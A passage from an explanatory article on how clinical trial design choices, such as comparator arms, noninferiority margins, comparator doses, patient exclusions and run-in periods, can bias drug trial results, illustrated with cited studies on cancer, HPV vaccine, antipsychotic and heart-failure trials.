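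Timothée Olivier, an oncologist at Geneva University Hospital, gives the example of ADAURA, a trial in patients who had undergone surgery to remove lung tumours. Patients took either osimertinib or a placebo for three years, and five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher with osimertinib. Olivier reports that 36.7% of the control patients relapsed and never received osimertinib, and 12.5% received no drug of its class. When the trial began in 2015, doctors already knew that this class was the best first treatment for a relapse, but they did not learn that osimertinib was the best drug in the class until the trial was enrolling. Nobody knows how much of the 10-point gain would remain if every control patient who relapsed had received osimertinib.

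Olivier also thinks approval can reward poor care after relapse, and contrasts two bladder cancer trials of immunotherapy given around the time of surgery. NIAGARA, an international trial, found a large survival benefit and led to approval, although its investigators had not reported how many control patients received immunotherapy after relapse. AMBASSADOR took place entirely in the United States, where relapsed patients had good access to immunotherapy. It found that the treatment delayed relapse but did not find that patients lived longer, and it did not lead to approval. However, the trials tested different drugs on different schedules, which could also explain their different results.

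A larger comparison only partly supports the argument. *Postprogression Access to Effective Targeted Therapy Tied to OS Benefit* (Targeted Oncology, 2026) reports an analysis of 52 trials that tested a drug as the first treatment for advanced cancer. In each case, the drug or its class had already prolonged survival when used later in treatment. On average, only 42% of control patients went on to receive a drug of that class. If this lack of access inflated the results, trials with better access should show smaller survival benefits. The researchers found no such relationship across all 52 trials or among the immunotherapy trials, but they found a moderate one among trials of targeted drugs (a correlation of about 0.45, of borderline statistical significance). Daniel Araujo, who led the work, suggests that immunotherapy may do more good when patients receive it early, and describes the findings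 as hypothesis-generating.

### Showing that a drug is not much worse

A sponsor that expects its drug to match the best available one, but not to beat it, can run a noninferiority trial. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, because some uncertainty always remains. The planners therefore set a margin, *M*, the largest loss of benefit they will accept in the new drug.

Suppose the established drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points more than a placebo in earlier trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Statisticians usually take the lower end, 7, as a cautious estimate of the effect. A new drug that was 7 points less effective than the established one might be no better than a placebo, so *M* has to be less than 7. If regulators want the new drug to keep at least half of that 7-point effect, *M* is 3.5.

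The trial then estimates the loss, *L*, which is the average improvement on the established drug minus the average improvement on the new one. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *L* is below the margin:

$$\hat{L}+1.96\times \mathrm{SE}(\hat{L})<M$$

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. If the estimated loss is 1 point and the interval runs from −1 to 3, the new drug passes, because 3 is less than the margin *M* of 3.5. The same data would fail with a margin of 2.5, so the planners must fix *M* before anyone sees the results. An interval from 0.5 to 3 would also pass, even though it shows that the new drug is worse than the old one.

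With this method, running a trial with too few patients, one of the tactics on Smith's list, doesn't help the sponsor. Such a trial has a large standard error, which pushes the upper end of the interval past the margin.

Careless conduct can help the sponsor of a noninferiority trial, though. Patients who skip their tablets shrink the difference between the groups, which makes it harder to show in an ordinary trial that a drug is better, but easier to show in a noninferiority trial that it is not much worse. Suppose the new drug lowers blood pressure by only 8 points, against 12 for the established drug and 3 for a placebo. The true loss is 4 points, so the new drug should fail. If half the patients in each group stop taking their tablets and respond as they would to a placebo, the average reductions become 5.5 and 7.5 points, and the loss falls to 2. With an interval of 0.6 to 3.4, the new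 drug passes.

Enrolling people who don't have the disease, or letting patients switch between drugs, also makes it easier to conclude that two drugs work equally well. Random measurement errors do not, because they widen the confidence interval around the difference between the drugs. Blinding gives less protection than usual in these trials, since a clinician who wants the drugs to look equal can give everyone similar scores without knowing who took which. Statisticians therefore often analyse the results twice, once with all patients counted in the group they were randomly assigned to and once with only those who followed the protocol. Neither analysis is a complete safeguard. In the second, the patients who followed the protocol in one group may differ from those who followed it in the other.

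If a trial has no placebo group, two drugs that both failed would look equally good, so the investigators have to assume that the established drug worked as well as it did in the old placebo trials. A placebo group would test that assumption, but the investigators may have chosen a noninferiority trial because a placebo would be unethical.

The losses can also build up over a series of drugs. Suppose a second drug keeps 60% of the first one's effect and becomes the comparator for a third, which keeps 60% of the second's, and so on. After three steps the proportion left is

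$$0.6\times0.6\times0.6=0.216$$

or about 22%. A 9-point effect would have shrunk to less than 2 points, although every drug in the series had passed a test against the one before. This is close to a worst case. If the margin requires a drug to keep 60% of the effect, a drug that keeps exactly 60% has only about a 1 in 40 chance of passing a well-run trial, and three such passes in a row would be very unlikely. Smaller losses are easier to miss. Drugs that each keep 80% would pass much more often, and after three steps about half the original effect would remain. Planners can prevent the slide by always using the best established drug as the comparator, instead of the latest one to pass.

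*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco and colleagues, 2015) took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and examined the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of these, which enrolled 82% of all the participants. Only three of the 182 set truly opposing companies against each other. Noninferiority and equivalence designs were more common in industry trials than in the others (equivalence designs test whether two treatments differ by more than a margin in either direction). Of the 57 industry-funded trials that used either design, 55 gave the result the sponsor wanted.

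Most of that record can be explained without bias. Planners commonly choose enough patients to give a drug that is as good as its comparator an 80% to 90% chance of passing. A company that tests close relatives of successful drugs should therefore pass most of the time, and the failures may be missing because nobody published them. Flacco and colleagues also found that industry funding (odds ratio 2.8) and noninferiority or equivalence designs (odds ratio 3.2) were each associated with favourable results. Their figures cannot show whether the 57 margins were too generous.

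### The aluminium control in HPV vaccine trials

Sometimes the disagreement is over what the control injection contains. Gardasil is Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. It combines virus-like particles with an aluminium adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. About 30,000 people took part in the trials behind its approval in 2006. In the main trials, the control group received the adjuvant without the particles, and the published papers described the trials as placebo-controlled. *Literature review of vaccine-related adverse events reported from HPV vaccination in randomized controlled trials* covers thirteen reports on Gardasil and a similar vaccine. The control contained aluminium in twelve of them and was saline in the other.

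Jefferson objects that an adjuvant cannot be a placebo, because its purpose is to provoke the immune system. If the adjuvant causes harm, it will do so in both groups, and the comparison may hide the harm. Doshi, Bourgeois and colleagues (2020), in *Adjuvant-containing control arms in pivotal quadrivalent human papillomavirus vaccine trials*, add that the main publications did not explain why the control contained an adjuvant. They argue that the choice went against the advice of regulators and public health bodies, which recommend comparing an experimental vaccine with either an inert substance or an effective, approved vaccine.

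*Incompletely Reported Important Methodological Details* (Bourgeois, Doshi and colleagues, 2020), a letter about one of the trials, quotes Merck documents that give reasons for including aluminium in the control. The company wanted the two injections to be indistinguishable. It also considered its adjuvant's safety well understood and the particles' safety less so, and a control with the same dose of aluminium would isolate any harm caused by the particles. The *Reply to Bourgeois et al.* argues that the control was a proper placebo because it contained no active vaccine, and that earlier papers had disclosed that it contained aluminium.

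Regulators accepted the trials as a basis for licensing the vaccine. The European Medicines Agency has also defended aluminium controls, citing the long record of aluminium adjuvants in other vaccines. That record is a reason to expect few serious harms from the adjuvant, but it comes from outside the trials.

Reactions at the injection site show how much the choice of control can matter. *Answering human papillomavirus vaccine concerns; a matter of science and time* reports them in 82.9% of people given the vaccine, 77.4% of those given the aluminium control and 49.5% of those given saline. The rate with the vaccine is therefore 5.5 percentage points higher than with aluminium, but 33.4 points higher than with saline. These figures come from several studies, so differences between the participants may account for part of the gap. The reply to Bourgeois and colleagues calls the aluminium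 injection inactive, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The figures also support Merck's concern about blinding, because people given saline might have guessed it when their arm wasn't sore. For reactions affecting the rest of the body, the same review reports no difference between vaccine and placebo.

Comparing the vaccine with its aluminium adjuvant is a fair test of whether the vaccine prevents HPV infection, since the adjuvant alone contains nothing from the virus for the immune system to recognise. The comparison can also reveal harms that the particles cause, alone or together with the adjuvant. It cannot measure harms that the adjuvant causes by itself, and a rare harm of that kind could be missed. This gap is not evidence that the adjuvant causes serious harm. *Concentrations, Number of Doses, and Formulations of Aluminium Adjuvants in Vaccines* (2023) pooled ten randomised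 trials and found no evidence that the amount or type of aluminium affected serious adverse events, but rated the certainty as low or very low. All the groups compared in those trials received aluminium, so the results do not fill the gap. A trial that gave one group the vaccine, another the adjuvant and a third saline would have measured the effects of the adjuvant separately from the effects of adding the particles.

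### When a placebo or an older treatment is fair

Merck's own older HPV vaccine was the right comparator when the company tested a successor that covers nine types of the virus. The older vaccine was already in use, and a placebo was no longer ethically acceptable. *Design of a large outcome trial* (Luxembourg, Bautista and colleagues, 2015) describes how the company used the older vaccine as the control instead. The older vaccine covers four of the nine types, so the control group received the protection that was already available. The trial could still show whether the new vaccine prevented disease caused by the other five types.

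A placebo is easiest to defend when no treatment has been shown to work. In the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in the 1940s, half the patients had only bed rest, and Mann and Djulbegovic consider this fair because no existing drug had shown a benefit in a controlled trial. A placebo can also be fair when every patient receives the standard treatment and is randomly assigned to receive either the new drug or a placebo as well. In conditions such as depression, where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in a given trial, a placebo group shows whether the trial could detect a benefit.

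The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, says that investigators should test a new treatment against the best proven one. It allows exceptions where no proven treatment exists, or where a placebo is needed for compelling scientific reasons and patients would face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. Similarly, international guidance that the FDA issued in 2001 generally rules out a placebo when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting injury, but permits one when going without treatment would cause patients only discomfort and they have given fully informed consent.

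Neither document settles what a company must prove to get a licence. American law requires evidence that a drug is safe and works, but generally not that it works better than existing drugs. Mann and Djulbegovic cite research showing that comparative data were available for only about half of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. Chinese regulators have asked for more in cancer research. According to Zhang and colleagues, 2021 guidance says that sponsors who choose an active control should consider whether it reflects the best treatment in current practice. Olivier wants regulators to go further and withhold approval unless control patients also receive good treatment after a relapse. The sponsor would agree a plan for this treatment before the trial starts and would pay for the treatment.

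## Setting the doses

A sponsor that picks the best available rival can still tilt the trial by giving patients too little of it, or too much. The effect of many drugs rises quickly over low doses and then levels off. A simple curve describes this:

$$\text{effect}=\text{maximum}\times\frac{D}{D+ED_{50}}$$

In a simple dose-response model, a dose *D* of a drug gives *D*/(*D* + ED₅₀) of its maximum effect, where ED₅₀ is the dose that gives half the maximum. If two drugs have identical curves, patients who take the first at three times its ED₅₀ get 3/(3+1), or 75%, of the maximum effect, while those who take the second at its ED₅₀ get 1/(1+1), or 50%. Swapping the doses would put the second drug ahead by the same 25 percentage points.

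A fair trial tests each drug at a similar point on its own dose-response curve. Equal amounts would not achieve this, because drugs differ in potency. For schizophrenia, doctors prescribe a few milligrams of risperidone a day but several hundred of quetiapine. The planners therefore have to know both curves, but a company has usually studied its own drug more closely than its rival's and may choose a poor dose for the rival drug out of ignorance.

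Too high a dose of the rival can help the sponsor as well. Once the curve has levelled off, more of a drug adds little benefit but may add many side effects. Suppose side effects follow the same kind of curve but reach half their maximum only at 20 times the ED₅₀ for benefit:

| Dose, as a multiple of ED₅₀ | Share of maximum benefit | Share of maximum side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
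| 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

If a sponsor gives its own drug at 10 times the ED₅₀ and an identical rival at 20 times, the rival will cause 50% more side effects. Its benefit will be only 4 points greater, a difference most trials would be too small to detect. The sponsor could then truthfully report that the two drugs worked about equally well and that patients tolerated its own better. A sponsor can therefore choose a high dose of the rival to claim fewer side effects, or a low dose to claim greater effectiveness.

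### Arthritis drugs and haloperidol

Early evidence came from trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon and colleagues, 1994) examined 56 trials linked to a manufacturer. The manufacturer's drug was superior to its rival in 29% of them and comparable in the rest. The James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits* cites the study as an example of sponsors comparing newer drugs with inappropriately low doses of older ones.

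Low doses of the rival drug cannot explain everything Rochon and colleagues found, since they should also make that drug safer. Of the 22 trials that identified one drug as less toxic, 86% favoured the manufacturer's drug, and only 12 of the 22 provided data to support the claim. The researchers suspected selective publication or biased interpretation. They found only nine trials without a link to a manufacturer, too few for a useful comparison.

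Later trials of rofecoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor, instead used relatively higher doses of the older drugs. *Randomized controlled trials of COX-2 inhibitors* measured doses in "defined daily doses", a standard unit based on the average maintenance dose, and found a median of one unit for rofecoxib and two for the older drugs. COX-2 inhibitors were supposed to be gentler on the stomach, so high doses of the older drugs would have made the comparison more favourable to rofecoxib. But in trials of celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, the median was two units for both celecoxib and the drugs it was compared with, and some arthritis patients need more than an average dose.

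The evidence of overdosing is stronger for haloperidol, an antipsychotic in wide use since the 1970s. It can cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness, which doctors call extrapyramidal side effects. In the 1990s, companies introduced second-generation antipsychotics that they promised would cause fewer of these effects, and many trials compared the new drugs with haloperidol. In *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2006), Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues checked the haloperidol doses in 49 of these trials. American labelling recommended 1 to 6 mg a day for moderate symptoms and 6 to 15 mg for severe ones. The average daily dose exceeded 6 mg in 46 trials and 15 mg in 17.

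Haloperidol's benefit begins to level off at a little over 3 mg, so most of these patients probably got more side effects for little extra benefit. Overdosing may also have made the drug look less effective, because drug-induced stiffness can make a patient seem withdrawn and emotionally flat, and both are symptoms of schizophrenia.

The high doses had some justification. Doctors sometimes exceeded the recommended range in ordinary practice, and official guidance allowed more for severely ill patients. But Hugenholtz and colleagues argue that strict entry criteria kept most severely ill patients out of the trials. Doses fell over time, from an average of about 19 mg in trials published up to 1994 to under 12 mg in later ones. The researchers did not separate company trials from others, so their figures show that high doses were common but not that sponsors were responsible.

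Geddes and colleagues had already tried to measure the consequences in a meta-analysis of 52 trials, published in 2000. According to Hugenholtz and colleagues, when the analysis allowed for excessive doses of the older drugs, the newer drugs were no longer more effective or better tolerated overall, and had only a modest advantage in extrapyramidal side effects.

### Rival sponsors and the same drugs

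As second-generation antipsychotics became the usual treatment, their makers began testing them against one another. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of these head-to-head trials. The maker of one of the drugs had wholly or partly funded 32 of them, and 30 of those had an abstract.

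The researchers masked the abstracts by changing the drug names to "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and replacing the doses with "x". A psychiatrist and an internist who did not know the funders then scored each abstract on a six-point scale for which drug it favoured and how strongly. They agreed on the favoured drug every time. It was the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and in 19 of the 21 that were peer-reviewed.

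Many of these wins contradicted one another. Eli Lilly's trials generally favoured its own drug, olanzapine, over risperidone, while Janssen's generally favoured its own drug, risperidone.

To look for an explanation, two of the researchers, who knew which company had sponsored each trial, read the full reports. They found that risperidone's maker had used 2 to 6 mg a day in its own trials, whereas competitors consistently used higher doses of the drug, up to 12 mg in some trials. For instance, *Change in level of productivity in the treatment of schizophrenia* reports an olanzapine trial that compared 10 to 20 mg of olanzapine with 4 to 12 mg of risperidone. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone's best range was 4 to 8 mg, and that higher doses caused more extrapyramidal side effects with no extra benefit. Even a minimum of 4 mg could be a problem, because doctors could not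 go lower when a patient had side effects.

Trials gave other drugs at doses that were too low. Several capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg the most effective dose. Some gave clozapine at an average of less than 400 mg, even to patients whose illness had resisted treatment, although other research had found doses of 600 or 900 mg highly effective in such patients.

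How fast the dose is raised can matter as much as the final dose. Doctors have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but not olanzapine. In a short trial, patients on risperidone or clozapine may therefore spend much of the time below an effective dose. Raising the dose faster would avoid this but could cause more side effects.

The choice of patients raised similar concerns. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when companies tested some of the newer drugs against it, so many patients could already have tried it. Reports seldom stated whether investigators had excluded people who had already taken the comparator without success. Including them would have put the comparator at a disadvantage. Some trials of "treatment-resistant" schizophrenia also admitted patients only because they could not tolerate an earlier drug, so it was unclear what a good result showed.

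Heres and colleagues also objected to some of the statistical methods. In two trials, a drug counted as noninferior if it kept just over 60% of the comparator's effect. One research group corrected for multiple tests in one study but not in a comparable one. A year-long comparison of ziprasidone with risperidone kept only the patients who had responded in the first phase, so its later results came from a very different population from the one it had enrolled.

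Heres and colleagues warned that they had no proof that any of these features had changed a result, which would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature. They described most of the problems as subtle and did not think the sponsors had meant to mislead anyone. Companies often took the dose range for a rival's drug from its official label, which could itself be wrong. A review of antipsychotic doses from the medical publisher MDedge criticised the original advice to reach 6 mg of risperidone within three days, because later studies found about 4 mg safest and most effective.

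### Pooling the measurements

Heres and colleagues had rated abstracts, in which the writers choose what to emphasise. Stefan Leucht, a member of that team, then led an analysis of the trials' measurements. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht and colleagues, 2009) combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants in total. Its main outcome was the change in total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a standard measure of schizophrenia symptoms.

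In the pooled results, the ranking of the drugs is no longer circular. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points and quetiapine by 3.7, and risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2. These differences are small compared with the average advantage of antipsychotics over a placebo, which is about 10 points.

When Leucht and colleagues left out the company-sponsored trials, the results did not change. They also tested whether a trial's result was associated with its sponsor, its doses or the ratio between the doses. They found no effect of dose, and an effect of sponsorship only in comparisons of clozapine with risperidone, where it was 6.3 points. Some companies' own trials favoured a competitor's drug. Aripiprazole's manufacturer sponsored two comparisons with olanzapine, which together favoured olanzapine by 5 points.

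Leucht and colleagues argue that companies highlight their drugs' benefits in abstracts, and that a meta-analysis avoids this by fixing the outcome in advance. On this view, much of the pattern in the masked abstracts came from emphasis, and less of it from dosing. Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics was too small to distinguish from zero, which is compatible with this view.

But the checks could have missed a real effect of dose. They compared whole trials instead of individual patients, which Leucht and colleagues say gives especially low statistical power. Opposite biases can also cancel out. If one company's doses added 3 points to olanzapine's advantage over risperidone and the other company's subtracted 3, the average would be accurate even though every trial was biased.

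The results for clozapine suggest that dose did matter in some trials. Leucht and colleagues regard clozapine as the more effective drug, but in their pooled results it did not outperform olanzapine or risperidone. They think low doses are the most likely reason. Five trials used less than about 210 mg a day, while two trials that had helped to establish clozapine's superiority over older drugs averaged 523 and 600 mg. In the two comparisons with risperidone that averaged more than 400 mg, clozapine was better by 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.5). But clozapine and risperidone were also the only pair with a sponsorship effect, so the influence of the dose is hard to separate from that of the sponsor. In two trials against olanzapine, clozapine showed no advantage even at the higher doses.

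### Doses in independent trials

The choice of doses can be disputed even when a trial has no commercial sponsor. The publicly funded Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), which reported its first results in 2005, compared the older drug perphenazine with newer antipsychotics in nearly 1,500 Americans. Patients were less likely to stop taking olanzapine than the other drugs, but some critics attributed this to a higher dose.

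In MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, the psychiatrist Henry Nasrallah compared the average doses in CATIE. Olanzapine averaged 20.1 mg a day. He gave the equivalent doses as 160 mg of ziprasidone (the CATIE average was 112.8 mg), 800 mg of quetiapine (543.4 mg) and 6 mg of risperidone (3.9 mg), so all three averages were roughly a third lower. Perphenazine averaged 20.8 mg, compared with an older community standard of 36 to 64 mg. Nasrallah disclosed financial ties to the makers of all four newer drugs.

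His comparison depends on which doses count as equivalent, and experts' estimates varied widely. If risperidone works best at about 4 mg, the dose in CATIE was almost exactly right. *Dose-Response Meta-Analysis of Antipsychotic Drugs for Acute Schizophrenia* puts the dose that achieves 95% of the maximum effect at 6.3 mg for risperidone and 186 mg for ziprasidone. By that standard, the doses of both drugs in CATIE were low.

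CATIE's doctors could adjust the dose, but only by giving between one and four identical capsules a day. A capsule held 7.5 mg of olanzapine, 200 mg of quetiapine or 1.5 mg of risperidone. The average doses work out to 2.7 capsules a day for olanzapine and quetiapine, and 2.6 for risperidone. Because these numbers are nearly equal, the relative doses depended mainly on how much of each drug the planners chose to put in a capsule.

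A recent Chinese trial, Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants (SINO), tested the drugs again without industry funding (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients*). It randomly assigned 3,067 hospital patients to one of seven drugs for six weeks. The staff who assessed symptoms did not know which drug a patient was taking, but the trial was not double blind.

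Olanzapine and risperidone reduced PANSS scores by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than quetiapine, aripiprazole and ziprasidone did. This largely agrees with Leucht's pooled results, and it makes it unlikely that sponsors' dosing alone produced the differences between the newer drugs. (Leucht is also one of SINO's authors.)

Neither olanzapine nor risperidone was significantly better than haloperidol or perphenazine. This result fits Geddes's conclusion about excessive doses, but it does not prove the drugs are equally effective. According to Freudenreich (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, SINO assigned only about 250 patients to each older drug, half as many as to each newer one. Leucht and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which olanzapine and risperidone were somewhat more effective than older drugs.

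Haloperidol caused more extrapyramidal side effects than any other drug in SINO, so the second-generation drugs' advantage on these side effects appears to be partly real, but it varies greatly among them. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* gives rates of 8% for quetiapine and 9% for olanzapine, but 26% to 55% for the other five drugs, three of which are also second-generation.

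Dai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal trajectory analysis of antipsychotic response in patients with schizophrenia*, describe the dosing rules in what appears to be the same trial. Doctors increased the dose over two weeks and then maintained it for four. Each drug's maximum dose had to exceed the bottom of the target range recommended by an international consensus study. This rule kept the planners from capping a drug below its effective range but did not prevent an excessive dose.

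Heres and colleagues suggested that a sponsor could ask the rival manufacturer to propose the dose range and schedule for its own drug. Otherwise, independent experts named in the published report could advise on the doses. Regulators could also check the protocol for obvious flaws before the trial began. The rival's advice might still be wrong, as risperidone's early label was, but it would come from a company with no interest in making the drug look bad.

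## Choosing the patients and the length of the trial

A trial that compares a drug with the right rival at the right dose can still mislead if its patients are unusual or it ends too soon. These are the choices of *p* and *t* in the notation for what a trial estimates. Randomisation makes the groups within a trial alike, but it does not make them resemble the people who will later take the drug.

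### Leaving out older and sicker patients

Many trials exclude people who are very old, have weak kidneys or take several other medicines, often to protect them from harm. These exclusions can also make a drug look safer. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1% of patients with healthy kidneys and 10% of patients with weak ones. A trial that admits only the first group will correctly report a rate of 1%. If 30% of the patients who later take the drug have weak kidneys, the rate among them all will be 3.7% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%).

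Something like this seems to have happened with spironolactone, an old diuretic. In 1999 a trial called RALES showed that it reduced deaths in severe heart failure. The trial's patients were about 65 on average, and the investigators had excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium because spironolactone can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. Doctors in Ontario then began prescribing the drug widely to older people. Among older heart-failure patients there who took ACE inhibitors, which also raise potassium, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001. Doctors may also have checked potassium less often than the investigators did, so the exclusions may not explain the whole rise.

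Excluding patients at high risk of death can also hide a drug's benefits. A drug that prevents a fifth of deaths saves two lives per 100 patients if ten would otherwise have died, and four if twenty would have.

Some patients object to being left out. In the 1980s, AIDS researchers wanted participants who had taken no other medication, which excluded people who had already tried to treat themselves. Pearce and colleagues describe this as a conflict between "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get clean data, and "pragmatic" ones, which allow the variety found in ordinary practice. AIDS activists won some concessions.

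Doctors can compare a patient with a trial's published list of exclusions. They have much less information for judging whether the results apply to that patient when investigators select participants by how they respond to the drug.

### Run-in periods

During a run-in period before randomisation, investigators give candidates the drug or a placebo and then drop some of them. *Application and impact of run-in studies* (Fralick, Avorn and colleagues, 2018) lists four groups that investigators remove: people who don't take their tablets, people who improve on a placebo, people who don't improve on the drug and people who can't tolerate it.

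Removing the last group lowers the rate of side effects in the trial. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a new drug during a run-in, and 200 of them are susceptible to a side effect. The investigators remove 160 of these 200. They then randomly assign the remaining 840 people, 420 to the drug and 420 to a placebo, with 20 of the 40 remaining susceptible people in each group. If the side effect appears only in susceptible people who take the drug, the rate in the drug group will be 4.8% (20 of 420), compared with 20% among all 1,000 candidates during the run-in.

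The comparison after randomisation is still fair, because the two groups of 420 are alike. A reader can even recover the original rate if the report gives the number removed and the reason:

$$\frac{160}{1000}+\frac{840}{1000}\times\frac{20}{420}=0.16+0.04=0.20$$

Without those details, nobody can do the calculation.

Trials of carvedilol for heart failure show the same effect in real data. The drug can worsen heart failure when patients first take it. Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, reanalysed an American trial in which 1,197 eligible patients entered a run-in on carvedilol. The investigators excluded 103 before randomisation, 67 because of adverse events. Of those 67, seventeen had worsening heart failure and seven died. After randomisation, adverse reactions led 5.7% of the carvedilol group and 7.8% of the placebo group to stop treatment,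 so carvedilol looked easier to tolerate than a placebo. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 non-fatal events from the run-in, the rate of such events was 5.1 per 1,000 patient-weeks on carvedilol and 2.8 on placebo.

That calculation is the least favourable to the drug. Nobody took a placebo during the run-in, so some of the 60 events may have come from the disease. Fewer patients died on carvedilol (3.2%) than on placebo (7.8%), and the drug kept its advantage even when all seven run-in deaths were counted against it. The run-in therefore distorted the drug's apparent tolerability much more than its apparent effect on survival.

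PARADIGM-HF, the large trial behind Novartis's heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, had two run-in phases. More than 10,500 patients first took the comparator, enalapril, and 10.5% of them left the trial. The rest then took the new drug, and about 10% of those left too. In each phase, roughly half of those who left did so because of adverse events. After both phases, the investigators randomised about 8,400 people who had tolerated both drugs for a few weeks. The new drug's American label warns that, because of this design, the trial's side-effect rates are lower than doctors should expect in practice. It is harder to tell which drug gained more from the run-ins, because the first removed people who did badly on enalapril and the second removed people who had coped with enalapril but not with the new drug.

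### Patients who take their tablets

Investigators also use run-ins to find people who will follow instructions. The Physicians' Health Study tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in American male doctors. After an 18-week run-in, the investigators excluded 33% of the candidates for poor adherence. Those who remained took about 90% of their tablets over five years, and aspirin cut their risk of a heart attack by 44%.

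Pablos-Méndez and colleagues estimated what the trial would have found with everyone in it. They assumed that the excluded people would have gone on missing their tablets, gained nothing from aspirin and had the same underlying risk as the rest. If *r* is the share of candidates whom the investigators randomised, the revised relative risk is

$$RR_{\text{revised}}=r\times RR_{\text{observed}}+(1-r)$$

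With *r* = 0.67, the relative risk is 0.67 × 0.56 + 0.33, or about 0.71. The number of people who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack rises from 541 to 807. If the excluded doctors had instead taken half their tablets and got half the benefit, the relative risk would have been 0.64.

A British trial in doctors, which had no such run-in and only 70% adherence, found a relative risk of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.24). Adherence may explain part of the difference between the two trials, but even the harsher correction brings the American figure only to 0.71, so chance or other differences probably contributed.

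The American result may still apply to patients who take their tablets, but Pablos-Méndez and colleagues say doctors are poor at predicting who those patients will be. They also point out that a run-in for adherence makes a negative result more convincing, because missed tablets can't explain it.

### Testing the drug on people it seems to help

Removing people who improve on a placebo has a milder effect. In a trial that added pindolol or a placebo to the antidepressant fluoxetine, investigators dropped 19 of 132 candidates because they had improved during a week on placebo. Of the patients they randomised, 75% responded to fluoxetine with pindolol and 59% to fluoxetine with placebo, a significant difference. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues calculated that including the 19 would have changed the figures to 78% and 65%, and the difference would not have been significant. They thought the run-in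 acceptable because the response rate in practice should be at least as high as in the trial. That is true of the response rate, but including the 19 would have reduced pindolol's advantage from about 16 points to 13.

Investigators can select more aggressively by randomising only people who have already improved on the drug. In one such trial of tacrine, an early treatment for Alzheimer's disease, 632 patients spent six weeks taking a placebo and two doses of the drug in varying order. Only 215 (34%) improved by at least four points on a standard scale while taking tacrine. After these 215 had spent two weeks on placebo, the investigators randomly assigned them to their best dose of tacrine or to a placebo for another six weeks.

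The tacrine group finished 2.4 points better on the scale's cognitive section, but two other measures, including the doctors' overall assessment, showed no significant difference. If the 417 patients who were not in the randomised phase would have gained nothing, the average gain across all 632 would have been about 0.8 points. The real figure could be higher or lower because those 417 were not tested in that phase, and Pablos-Méndez and colleagues knew of no published method for correcting such a result. The trial's report described the selection clearly and presented the findings as preliminary.

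The tacrine trial also had features of a randomised withdrawal trial, in which everyone takes the drug first and patients are then randomly assigned to continue or stop. Such a trial tests whether people who do well on a drug get worse without it, whereas a doctor writing a first prescription wants to know whether starting it will help. The answers can differ greatly. In one trial, heart-failure patients who stopped digoxin were 5.9 times as likely to get worse as those who continued. In another, which tested starting the drug, patients on placebo were only about 1.4 times as likely to go into hospital for heart failure as those on digoxin, and digoxin did not improve survival. The two trials measured different outcomes, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

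Stopping a drug can itself cause harm. When the tacrine patients switched to a placebo, their scores fell below where they had started, so some of the apparent benefit of staying on tacrine may have come from avoiding withdrawal effects. Keeping only early responders for a trial's later phase creates a related problem, as in the ziprasidone trial that Heres and colleagues criticised.

### When selection is justified

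A run-in can make a trial more useful if doctors select patients in the same way. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and continued the treatment only if a portable monitor showed that it worked. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did the same, randomising only patients whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed. More people died on the drugs than on placebo, and the trial stopped early. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues argue that the run-in made the result harder to dismiss, since doctors could not claim that the drugs had failed to suppress the irregular beats.

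The FDA accepts several kinds of selection, which its 2019 guidance calls enrichment. Investigators may choose patients whose measurements are stable or who take their tablets, to reduce random variation. They may choose people at high risk, so that the trial records more heart attacks or deaths. Or they may choose people likely to respond, such as cancer patients whose tumours have the mutation a drug targets. Each approach can give a clear answer with fewer participants, and the last can spare people a toxic drug that would not help them. Withdrawal trials also have an ethical advantage in chronic illness, because investigators can move patients off the placebo as soon as they relapse.

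Despite these benefits, applying the results is still a problem. A doctor can recognise patients like those in a trial that selected for a tumour mutation by testing for it before prescribing, but nobody can tell in advance who will respond to tacrine. For a drug like that, a doctor would have to repeat the run-in by prescribing it to everyone and stopping it in those who didn't improve. Patients would need to know the risks of that first phase too.

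### Choosing where to run the trial

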